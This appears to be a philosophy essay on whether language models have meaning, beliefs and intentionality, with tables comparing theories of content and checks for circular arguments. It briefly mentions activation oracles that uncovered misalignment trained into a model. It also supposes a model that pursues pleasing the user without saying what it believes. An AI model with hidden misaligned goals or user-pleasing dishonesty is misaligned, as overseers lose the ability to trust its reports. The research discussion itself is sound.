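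The meaning of a model's words is also derived on the theories of Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch, and Pepp, since it comes from earlier speakers. But "Peano" gets its meaning the same way when Lucy uses it, so derived meaning alone doesn't distinguish models from people.

### Words as conventions

Grindrod wants to show that models can use words meaningfully without copying particular human sentences or having mental states. He starts from Gareth Evans's distinction between the producers of a name, who can add information from their own dealings with the person or thing it names, and its consumers, who only draw on that information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. Evans thought speakers also had to intend to take part in the practice of using the name, but Grindrod considers a version of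 the theory without this condition.

Grindrod also applies Millikan's theory to words. People keep using a word or a type of sentence because doing so is useful to both speakers and hearers. The function of declarative sentences, for example, is to give hearers true beliefs. A new occurrence of a word has the word's usual function if that function helps to explain why the word occurred again. If an ant traces a word by accident, the word's function doesn't help to explain the tracing. Grindrod thinks it does help to explain why a language model produces a word, because the model has learned a great deal about the circumstances in which people use it.

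This is a good account of how a model could follow a convention without first thinking about it, but it is less clear how the model benefits as a speaker. We could say that people keep running the model because its sentences are useful to them, but the explanation would then depend on human purposes again. Grindrod calls the meaning non-derivative because the model isn't merely copying, but he accepts that the model depends on an existing language. By the origin test, its words have derived meaning, much as an ordinary speaker's do.

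### Libraries and new names

Lederman and Mahowald examine a view they call "bibliotechnism", according to which language models, like libraries or photocopiers, pass on what people have written but have no beliefs, desires or intentions. An obvious objection is that models write sentences nobody has written before, and it is unclear how a new sentence could inherit a meaning.

Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that replaces the names in sentences. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it has meaning because the program copies the words and preserves their structure. A program that picks single words at random might produce the original sentence by luck. Its words would have meanings, but Lederman and Mahowald think the whole sentence would mean nothing, like a sentence formed in sand by the wind.

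They argue that language models are more like the first program because the models preserve intelligibility: a model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if English words had entirely different meanings but occurred in the same patterns, a model would learn the same weights and produce the same output. But a photocopier would also produce the same marks if the original's words had different meanings, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning. Their objection therefore needs to rely on the difference between copying a text and composing a new one.

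New names are a bigger problem for bibliotechnism. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and list some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if it is new, as the task required, no training text uses it for him. They also describe a model drawing a picture out of keyboard characters and naming its parts, which nobody can have referred to before because they didn't exist.

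Could the new names get their meaning from human intentions in some other way? Lederman and Mahowald consider four sources:

- **People who rate answers in training.** Models without this training also produce text that seems meaningful.
- **The designers.** This leads back to the problem of the two teams.
- **The user.** A program that generates random prompts might happen to produce the same request, and they think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre.
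- **The reader.** They find this the most promising source, but it seems to count too much as language. If a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before wet days, we could learn about the weather from it, but the frog wouldn't be using the English word.

A bibliotechnist could also say that a new name is short for a description made of old words. "Marion Starlight" would then refer to whoever fits the facts in the text. But if the model gets one of those facts wrong and the name still refers to Robespierre, as Lucy's "Peano" still refers to Peano, something other than the description must connect the name with him. We could look for this connection by altering whatever state in the model carries information about Robespierre and checking whether the story of Marion Starlight changes to match.

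Lederman and Mahowald's solution is that the model may have intentions. On an interpretationist view, a model has intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well enough. It could then name things as people do, and a new name would get its meaning from the model's intentions rather than from an earlier human use.

| View | What gives a model's words meaning | Kind of meaning |
|---|---|---|
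| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Nothing; readers supply an interpretation | As-if |
| Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch, Pepp | A chain of earlier uses | Derived |
| Wheeler | The designers' intentions | Derived |
| Grindrod | An existing practice or convention | Derived by the origin test, as for human speakers |
| Bibliotechnism | Human text that the model copies and recombines | Derived |
| Lederman and Mahowald's solution for new names | The model's own intentions | Original, if those intentions are original |

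### Whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions

In a 2026 paper in *Philosophy of AI*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether language models represent the world internally and whether they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They conclude that the models have robust internal representations, but leave the second question open.

Some of Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence for representations comes from Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who used probes to read the locations of cities and landmarks from the activity of Llama-2 models. Researchers at Anthropic also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for possible rhymes before writing the line leading up to them, and that it activated many of the same features for a concept in English, French and Chinese. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of their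 conditions for representation to a degree, but think language models meet them much more fully.

Having a belief involves being disposed to act in certain ways, as well as having a representation. If Joe believes there are apples in the cupboard, he is disposed to look there when he wants one. Someone who attributes beliefs to a model must therefore consider what the model is disposed to do as well as what it represents.

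Programs that write software provide some evidence of such dispositions. They divide a job into steps, run tests and change their plans when something fails. A natural explanation refers to what they believe about the code and what they are trying to achieve. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that behaviour can invite such descriptions without justifying them, and that better performance may only strengthen the illusion. Interpretationists can reply that an attribution is justified only if it explains behaviour well. By that standard, people were not justified in crediting the simple chatbot ELIZA with understanding, because a description of its stored rules predicted its mistakes better.

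Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for doubt. They say that users set an agent's goals and that current agents start each session without memories of earlier ones. Neither point seems decisive, because a person can adopt a goal that somebody else suggested, and someone with severe amnesia still has beliefs. Developers can also give an agent memory.

They think instability is the most serious problem. Slightly rewording a request can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal. One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so an agent that plays chess today needn't share the goals of one that wrote poetry yesterday. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply could explain almost any inconsistency, so we would need a way to find out what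 the model believes without relying on what it says.

Millière and Buckner report that Patrick Butlin distinguishes agency from desire. On his account, a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs because they help it reach a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Many systems built on language models are arguably agents, but most fall short of the standard for desire because designers specify their goals and the systems don't develop a unified set of their own. On this distinction, an agent can pursue a goal without wanting anything as a person does.

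### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions in 2024 for a state that is enough like a belief:

1. **Accuracy.** It should generally track the truth.
2. **Coherence.** It should fit logically with the model's other states. A model that represents a sentence as true should represent its negation as false.
3. **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the state should work for different subjects.
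4. **Use.** The model should use the state in producing its output.

The first condition applies to a kind of state rather than to each individual state, because a single belief can be false. The second and third conditions help distinguish a representation of truth from something that usually accompanies truth. In a separate 2024 study, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes meant to detect from a model's activity whether a statement was true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements used in training.

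A probe can do worse than guessing if it responds to a sentence's subject matter and ignores the word "not". If it classifies 90 per cent of the original statements correctly, it will be right about only 10 per cent of their negations, because it classifies each negation the same way as the original. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes may have learned something similar, such as whether a sentence resembled a simple positive statement from Wikipedia.

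This result is strong evidence against those probes, but it doesn't show that the models had no beliefs or that later methods must fail. Since then, researchers have developed "activation oracles", which Goldstein and Levinstein describe as language models trained to take another network's activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary words. Adam Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2026 that such oracles could uncover misalignment that further training had introduced into a model. This is an advance on a probe with a single fixed question. To show that an oracle had found beliefs, researchers would still need to check its answers about negations, different subjects and the model's later behaviour.

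Degrees of belief are even harder to measure. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argued in 2025 that we can't rely on a model's next-word probabilities to measure them, because confidence in a word differs from confidence in a claim. The model that gave "Sydney" a probability of one tenth, to match its training texts, doesn't necessarily believe there is a one in ten chance that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

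### Translating activity into sentences

David Chalmers has proposed "propositional interpretability", which aims to read a system's attitudes from its internal states. According to Millière and Buckner, he wants to look for "generalized propositional attitudes", which needn't share every feature of human belief and desire. Without first deciding whether a model has a mind, researchers might find, for example, that it represents a test as easy and has the goal of passing it.

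Activation oracles could help with this programme because they translate a network's activity into sentences, but a translation may not settle what a state is about. Suppose we apply an oracle to the model trained on many copies of "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and it prints "Sydney is the capital of Australia." The state might represent Sydney as the capital, or it might represent that people often write this sentence. An oracle trained to print statements about the world could give the same translation in both cases.

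We can check a translation by altering the state and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the translation predicts. We can also test a translation tool on models that researchers have deliberately given a particular piece of information. These checks can show that a translation predicts behaviour, but to call it correct in the full sense we need a theory of what the state's content is. The sentence the tool prints can't provide that theory, because its own meaning is derived from English.

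### A verdict on one state

The Llama-2 models provide a good state to test. When a model processes the name of a town, researchers can read a location from its activity. Suppose most of the training texts place a southern town in the north of its country. The model's state puts the town in the north, and its output directs a traveller to drive north.

The state probably has the first mark of intentionality, which is that its object need not exist. This way of encoding a location doesn't require the town to be real, so the model could presumably also place an invented town on its map. We could check this by giving the model a story set in an invented town.

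The state may also have some aspectual shape. A model could connect a fact with a town's old name but not with its new one. Such a failure is plausible given the evidence Goldstein and Levinstein mention that models can handle "A is B" and still fail on "B is A". But if the state carries only a pair of coordinates, it presents the town in the same way under either name, and the distinction between the names would belong to other states of the model.

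Whether the state has the third mark, the capacity to misrepresent, depends on our theory of content:

| Theory | What the state is about | Is it wrong about the town? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske's condition | Whatever its occurrence guarantees, perhaps only what the texts report | No |
| Fodor | Probably what the texts report, since the town affects the state only through them | Probably not |
| Butlin's view in 2021 | Patterns of words | No |
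| Selection for tracking places, as a means to prediction or to true answers | The town's location | Yes |
| Neander | Nothing, since a network has no biological functions | No |
| The moderate claim about phenomenal intentionality | Nothing in its own right, unless the content comes from the model's own experiences | Only if it has such content |
| Interpretationism | The town's location, if attributing a belief about it explains enough of what the model does | Yes, on that condition |

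The results for Dretske and Fodor count less against language models than they seem to. The same reasoning could imply that a person's thought about a dog is really about light on the retina, because dogs affect the thought only through light. Anyone who rejects that conclusion about people needs a different reason to accept the parallel conclusion about the model.

Selection seems to give the best reason to call the state wrong. The model's map corresponds to real places, which could have helped the model answer many different questions. If training kept the map for that reason, each state on it could represent a location by the same rule, as each new honeybee dance does on Millikan's theory. The state for this town would then be false even though the texts supported it. But nearby towns also tend to appear together in texts, so a record of word patterns might look like a map too.

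To decide between these explanations, researchers could change the town's location from north to south in the model's activity. If the model's directions, estimated travel times and description of the local climate changed to fit the new location, we would have good evidence that it used the state as a map. We would also want evidence that training had kept the state because it helped with such answers. Together, these findings would make a strong case for calling the unedited state a mistake about the town, but only for someone who accepts that training can create functions. On that view, the state's content could be original, because the engineers chose the training score without deciding what the state would represent. Calling the state a belief would require more evidence, starting with whether the model that places the town in the north also rejects the statement that it is not there.

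## Checking a verdict for circular reasoning

Whether the model's state is wrong about the town depends on which theory of content we accept, and we may be tempted to pick the theory that gives the verdict we already favour. People who are sure that machines have no minds will tend to require consciousness for content, while people who are impressed by machines will tend to require only good performance. An argument that starts from such a choice can be valid and still give nobody a reason to change their mind.

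### Begging the question

An argument begs the question if it uses a premise that nobody would accept who did not already accept the conclusion. Here is a possible example:

1. Only living things have beliefs.
2. No language model is alive.
3. So no language model has beliefs.

The argument is valid, because if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. But a valid argument can still be circular, as "It is raining, so it is raining" is. If somebody's only reason for accepting that only living things have beliefs is that nothing lifeless has them, computers included, then they have used the conclusion to support the premise. Cochrane has a different reason, that beliefs require goals and only living things generate their own goals. His reason may be a bad one, but it doesn't beg the question. So we can't tell from an argument's form alone whether it begs the question.

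*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants to prove that Jones is guilty of first-degree murder. The prosecutor can't offer as evidence that Jones murdered Smith with malice aforethought. This may be true, and the prosecutor may even know it, but it is too close to what the jury has to decide. Similarly, anyone who doubts that there is a Loch Ness monster will doubt that people have seen it. They can accept that people have *reported* seeing it, so the reports are a better place to start.

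### Definitions that settle the answer in advance

A critic of machine minds argues in a circle if they define "genuine" aboutness as something only conscious or living things can have and give no reason for the restriction. Requiring consciousness isn't always circular, because some philosophers argue that nothing else could determine that a thought is about rabbits rather than something else.

The word "just" can also make an argument circular. Cappelen and Dever point out that "ChatGPT completes text" doesn't imply "ChatGPT just completes text", any more than "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" implies that he is just a basketball player. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, use the name "Justaism" for the habit of dismissing models as "just" next-token predictors without specifying which capacity the models lack.

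A more careful critic might claim that next-token prediction fully explains what models do. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "what models do" includes understanding questions, the critic has admitted that models understand, and if it doesn't, the critic has assumed that they don't. But the critic can avoid both problems by describing what needs explaining neutrally, as the strings of characters a model produces, and arguing that we can explain those without mentioning understanding.

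*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for such an argument. The critic's explanation has to compete with the one that mentions understanding, and it has to be better. Neither condition is easy to meet. We don't usually think that explaining someone's behaviour by neurons competes with explaining it by beliefs. And "it predicts the next token" fits a model that passes a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs just as well as one that fails, so it gives us little idea of what the model will do.

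The opposite mistake is to define aboutness so that a successful machine must have it, for example by saying that a state is about whatever it helps a system predict. Anyone who doubted that predictors have aboutness would reject this definition as changing the subject. They would ask whether aboutness in this new sense is the same property that a belief about the weather has.

### Words that hide the conclusion

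Circularity is harder to notice when it comes from an ordinary technical word. Engineers use several words that have both a plain meaning and a meaning that implies aboutness.

| Word | Plain meaning | What it may suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A number that is larger when the network gave the next token a lower probability | The network took things to be one way and they were another |
| Goal | A state that the system tends to reach | The system wants something |
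| Information | A lawful connection between two states | One state tells the system about the other |
| Accurate | Matching a record that somebody chose for comparison | Making a true claim about the world |

Suppose someone argues that training reduces a network's errors, that only something that represents the world can make errors, and that the network therefore represents the world. The second claim uses "errors" in a stronger sense than the first. If we replace the word in the first claim with "a number that depends on the next token's probability", the conclusion no longer follows.

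Grzankowski and colleagues notice a similar risk in their own paper, where they compare some failures of language models to human cognitive biases. Calling these failures "cognitive" might seem to assume that models have cognition, so they say they would readily describe the failures instead as unexpected but systematic departures from the best performance.

### Five checks

We can check a criterion of intentionality as follows:

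1. State it without intentional words. If it mentions goals, errors or meanings, say what these are in terms that somebody on the other side could apply.
2. Check that it can fail. A rock can count as pursuing a goal optimally if we may choose the goal afterwards, so that criterion tells us nothing. A criterion that no machine could meet, whatever we discovered about it, is no better as a test of machines.
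3. Apply it to cases on which both sides agree before applying it to the disputed one. Otherwise it is too easy to adjust the criterion until it gives the answer we want.
4. Swap the brain for the machine, or the machine for the brain. If the verdict changes, ask which difference between them changed it and why that difference matters.
5. Ask for a reason to accept the criterion that doesn't rest on the verdict.

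The swap is especially useful with arguments from silly mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say "two", although the Ark was Noah's. We don't conclude from this that they can't reason. Some early or smaller language models gave the same answer, and we would need a further reason to draw that conclusion about them.

A criterion that passes all five checks can still be false. A failed check doesn't prove the criterion false, but it usually shows where an argument needs more support.

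### Keshet's argument from probabilities

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models aren't morally responsible for what they write. The part of the argument that concerns intentionality goes roughly like this:

1. Moral responsibility requires being able to commit oneself to an action, and this requires intrinsic intentionality.
2. A language model turns a sequence of tokens into probabilities for the next one, using patterns it learned from text. A sampling procedure then selects a token.
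3. So the model's intentionality is only derived.
4. So the model isn't morally responsible.

The doubtful step is the inference from how a model works to the claim that its intentionality is only derived. Keshet defines intrinsic intentionality as aboutness that is inherent to a system and gives its states meaning for the system itself. If someone thinks there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, that person is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only malfunctioning. Most people would agree about both cases, but the definition gives us no way to find out whether a state has meaning *for* a system, so we can't apply it to a language model unless we already know whether anything can have meaning for the model.

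Describing the model as a mapping from inputs to probabilities doesn't show that it lacks intentionality, because we could also describe a brain as turning signals from the senses into signals to the muscles, with some randomness. Keshet accepts that intrinsic intentionality may be physically realised, so a correct description of a system's workings can't rule it out just by not mentioning it. Keshet also infers from the training objective that a model's competence comes from recognising patterns and not from any grasp of meaning. This is very close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The argument does beg the question here, since a reader would accept the inference only if they already believed that no such mapping could grasp meaning.

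Other parts of the argument aren't circular. Keshet is right that picking a token at random isn't making a choice, and the same would be true of a person who decided everything by tossing a coin. So randomness doesn't give a model authorship of what it writes, though something else about the model might.

Keshet's point about grounding is stronger. A model trained only on text learns how tokens relate to other tokens, whereas people also see and touch the things their words stand for. This difference is clear, and someone undecided about machine minds could think it important. It can also be tested. Keshet cites studies in which models that take in images or sound often neglected these inputs and relied mainly on text. But if this is the reason for denying such models intrinsic intentionality, it will weaken as they make better use of images and sound.

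Keshet could reply that the burden of proof lies with those who think models mean something, and the paper does say there is "no evidence" of comprehension or of a first-person perspective. That argument would justify not holding models responsible yet, but it wouldn't establish that their intentionality is only derived.

One of Keshet's examples suggests a better test. A model may write that people ought to keep promises, and later justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. We could show the model both passages, ask it to resolve the conflict, and see whether it keeps to its answer in later cases. If it failed, we would have evidence against commitment, and that evidence wouldn't depend on any view about probabilities.

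### Choi's quantitative definition

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, reaches the opposite verdict. If C is the length of a complete description of a system, in bits, and N is the number of independent outputs it can produce, its intelligence density is

I = log N / C.

Outputs are independent if knowing one barely helps to predict another. Choi compares two ways to multiply. A stored table of every product up to 100 × 100 has 10,000 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is about 0.0002, and a larger table has an even lower density. The method taught in schools needs about 800 bits, including a small table of single-digit products. Since there are about 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, its density is about 6.6n/800. That is about 0.02 for two-digit numbers and about 8 for thousand-digit numbers, and it keeps rising without limit. Choi says that a system whose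 density rises like this knows multiplication, whereas the table only memorises it.

The argument about intentionality is then:

1. A system knows a domain if and only if it can produce ever more independent outputs as the domain grows, while its description stays the same length.
2. A system can do this if and only if it applies a fixed, finite rule, F, over and over.
3. Intentionality is the existence of F.
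4. Language models apply such a rule each time they compute the next token.
5. So language models have intentionality.

Choi denies that identifying intentionality with F is a stipulation, and calls it "a rereading" of the equivalence between knowing and having F. But that equivalence concerns only "knowing" in Choi's technical sense, not aboutness. To reach the third premise, we would also have to accept that knowing in this sense *is* intentionality. Searle and Keshet would accept that only if they had already given up their own views, so the argument begs the question against them. Choi partly recognises this, and describes the account as a competing frame, not a refutation of Searle on his own terms.

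The definition does well on some of the other checks. It applies equally to brains and machines, and it excludes some things, such as rocks and circuits that need more parts to add longer numbers. It also excludes Block's conversation machine. If that machine stored a reply to every possible 100-word conversation in a 10,000-word vocabulary, it would have 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

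One of the hidden words, "goal", does appear, because part of F signals whether "the goal has been reached". This is easy to repair, because in Choi's example of a man who multiplies by repeated addition, that part only checks whether a counter has reached a certain number.

The agreed cases are a bigger problem. A short program that copies whatever text we give it satisfies Choi's condition, because it can copy texts of any length, its copies of unrelated texts are independent of each other, and it never gets longer. Yet hardly anyone thinks that a copying program has thoughts about anything. Choi could say that the program knows how to copy, but it would apply the same rule to weather reports and recipes, so the rule can't explain why one text is about rain and another about soup.

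The existence of F also does not determine when a state is wrong. Choi says correctness is relative to a domain, since 1 + 1 = 0 is correct in some number systems. If someone else has to specify the domain, the system is much like the coin detector, whose correct response depended on the country it was in.

Choi's best reply would be to compare the identification with successful ones in science. Physicists identified lightning with an electrical discharge because this explained what people already knew about lightning. Choi would likewise have to show how F explains the marks of intentionality, such as the fact that a state can present a town as being where it isn't. That would support the definition without relying on the verdict about machines.

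### Cappelen and Dever's argument from answers

Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. The steps that lead to beliefs and intentions are these:

1. ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them.
2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows something believes it.
3. Answering a question is an action, and anything that acts has intentions.
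4. So ChatGPT has beliefs and intentions.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) also infers knowledge from correct answers and belief from knowledge, but warns that not every state that represents something is a belief. If someone wrongly believes that they are the head chef at a French restaurant, the belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas merely imagining it needn't be defective at all. So we would want to know whether a model's states are also defective simply because they are false.

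The main danger of circularity is in the first premise. Someone who denies that ChatGPT believes anything will usually also deny that it understands or answers questions, except in a loose sense. They will say only that it prints "Paris" when somebody types a question about the capital of France. Cappelen and Dever anticipate this objection and support the premise with another argument. They argue that people are right well over 99 per cent of the time about which things have mental states, so the fact that a great many people judge that language models say and believe things is strong evidence that the models do.

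This supporting argument isn't circular, because both sides agree about the cases in the record. We rarely think that a refrigerator has beliefs or that a person has none. Cappelen and Dever also agree with the sceptic that the early chatbot ELIZA had no mind, and they think it fooled few people for long.

But the record doesn't cover cases like this one. Until recently, almost everything that could hold a long conversation was a person, so we could have been right nearly every time by treating fluent conversation as a sign of a mind. That method may still fail with chatbots. Cappelen and Dever answer that we don't seem to rely on outward signs of being human, since we attribute mental states to very strange creatures in fiction. But readers know that those creatures have minds because the writer has stipulated it. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) holds that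 people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions, which is another reason not to treat those judgements as straightforward observations.

One of Cappelen and Dever's replies seems to beg the question. A sceptic might worry that we haven't yet talked to Claude for long enough to see through an illusion like ELIZA's. Cappelen and Dever answer that this worry matters only if we take seriously the possibility that Claude has no mental states, and that nobody has given us a reason to. But the sceptic is asking us to consider that possibility.

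They also like to turn objections round. If a critic says that answering questions requires intrinsic intentionality, which models lack, they reply that models answer questions and so must have it. This can be a good reply. Suppose we have Smith's signed confession to a shooting, and someone objects that the shooter must own a gun, while fewer than half the people in the area do. We should conclude that Smith probably owns one. If the case against Smith were weak and a thorough search had found no gun, we should doubt his guilt instead. So the reply works only if "ChatGPT answers questions" has better support than "ChatGPT lacks intrinsic intentionality". The critic doubts the first claim for much the same reason that they accept the second.

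Cappelen and Dever could fairly reply that they are offering evidence, not a definition. If we find Jones holding a knife over a corpse, it is reasonable to suspect him even though he might be innocent. Similarly, fluent conversation can be evidence of a mind even if it could occur without one. Critics then have to identify something that models lack, and show that it matters and that people have it.

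Grzankowski and colleagues defend a more modest version, in which everyday talk about models' beliefs is a starting point that later evidence can overturn. They suggest that a model has beliefs in a "lean" sense if it has internal states with the right contents and the right effects on what it does. This is easier to defend than the claim that models are full agents, but we still need a theory of what contents the states have.

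### Trying the criteria on the same cases

Each column of the table shows whether each thing would have original intentionality if the criterion at the top were enough for it. Most people agree about the first four cases, and the agreed answers are in brackets.

| Case | Lawful correlation | Reliably reaching a target state | A function from selection or learning | Beliefs explain more than a plainer description | Experience | Choi's F |
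|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person thinking that it is raining (yes) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A compass (no) | Yes | Yes, as the needle swings back to north | No | No | No | No |
| A thermostat with its heater (no) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| A copying program (no) | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| A frog's fly detector | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Doubtful | If the frog is conscious | Probably not |
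| A mouse seeking cheese | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the mouse is conscious | Unclear |
| A language model | Yes | On some tasks | If training can give functions | If they explain enough | If the model is conscious | Yes |
| **Right about the agreed cases?** | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The criteria based on correlation, reaching a target state and Choi's F each apply to something that seems to have no aboutness of its own. The criteria based on function, explanation and experience get all four agreed cases right, but each has trouble with another case. For function, it is Swampman, who many people think would have beliefs although he has no history. For explanation, it is Block's conversation machine, which many people think would have no beliefs although beliefs would explain what it said. For experience, it is an unconscious sexist belief, which many people think is about women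 although there is nothing it is like to have it.

### Whether any case is neutral

Some philosophers would reject even the agreed cases. Dennett was willing to credit a thermostat with minimal beliefs, and some defenders of teleosemantics attribute representations to bacteria. Others have denied that people have beliefs at all. So any choice of starting cases seems to favour some theories over others. Millière and Buckner also think that researchers' unstated assumptions about meaning and representation determine which findings they treat as relevant, which helps explain how well-informed people can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

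An argument needs premises that its intended audience, though not necessarily everyone, can accept without first accepting its conclusion. Searle can't use the premise that thermostats believe nothing against Dennett, who rejects it, but he can use it against a critic of machine minds who accepts it. Both Searle and Dennett can use the example of the person who thinks that it is raining.

We can also change our minds about a case. Cappelen and Dever point out that biologists could find frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog. A theory can later correct how people first sorted things. For example, most biologists no longer count kelp as a plant. So a theory on which thermostats have beliefs isn't refuted at once, but its defenders should explain what we gain by reclassifying thermostats. It would be circular to reclassify them only because that makes the desired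 verdict about language models easier to reach.

The objection is harder to answer when it concerns what the agreed cases leave out. They include a person and some simple devices, and a language model isn't much like either. The criteria based on function, explanation and experience give the same verdicts on the person and the devices but can give different verdicts on the model. Adding more simple devices, such as compasses, wouldn't help us choose between the criteria. We need the kind of reason the fifth check requires, such as that a history of selection explains how a state can be wrong.

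Without an agreed reason for the verdict, we can still state it as a conditional, such as "If training can give a state the function of tracking places, and gave the model's state that function, then the state is wrong about the town." Someone who thinks that only conscious beings have original intentionality can accept this conditional but deny that training can give any state such a function. The two sides would then be arguing about what training can do rather than whether to call the model's state "genuine".
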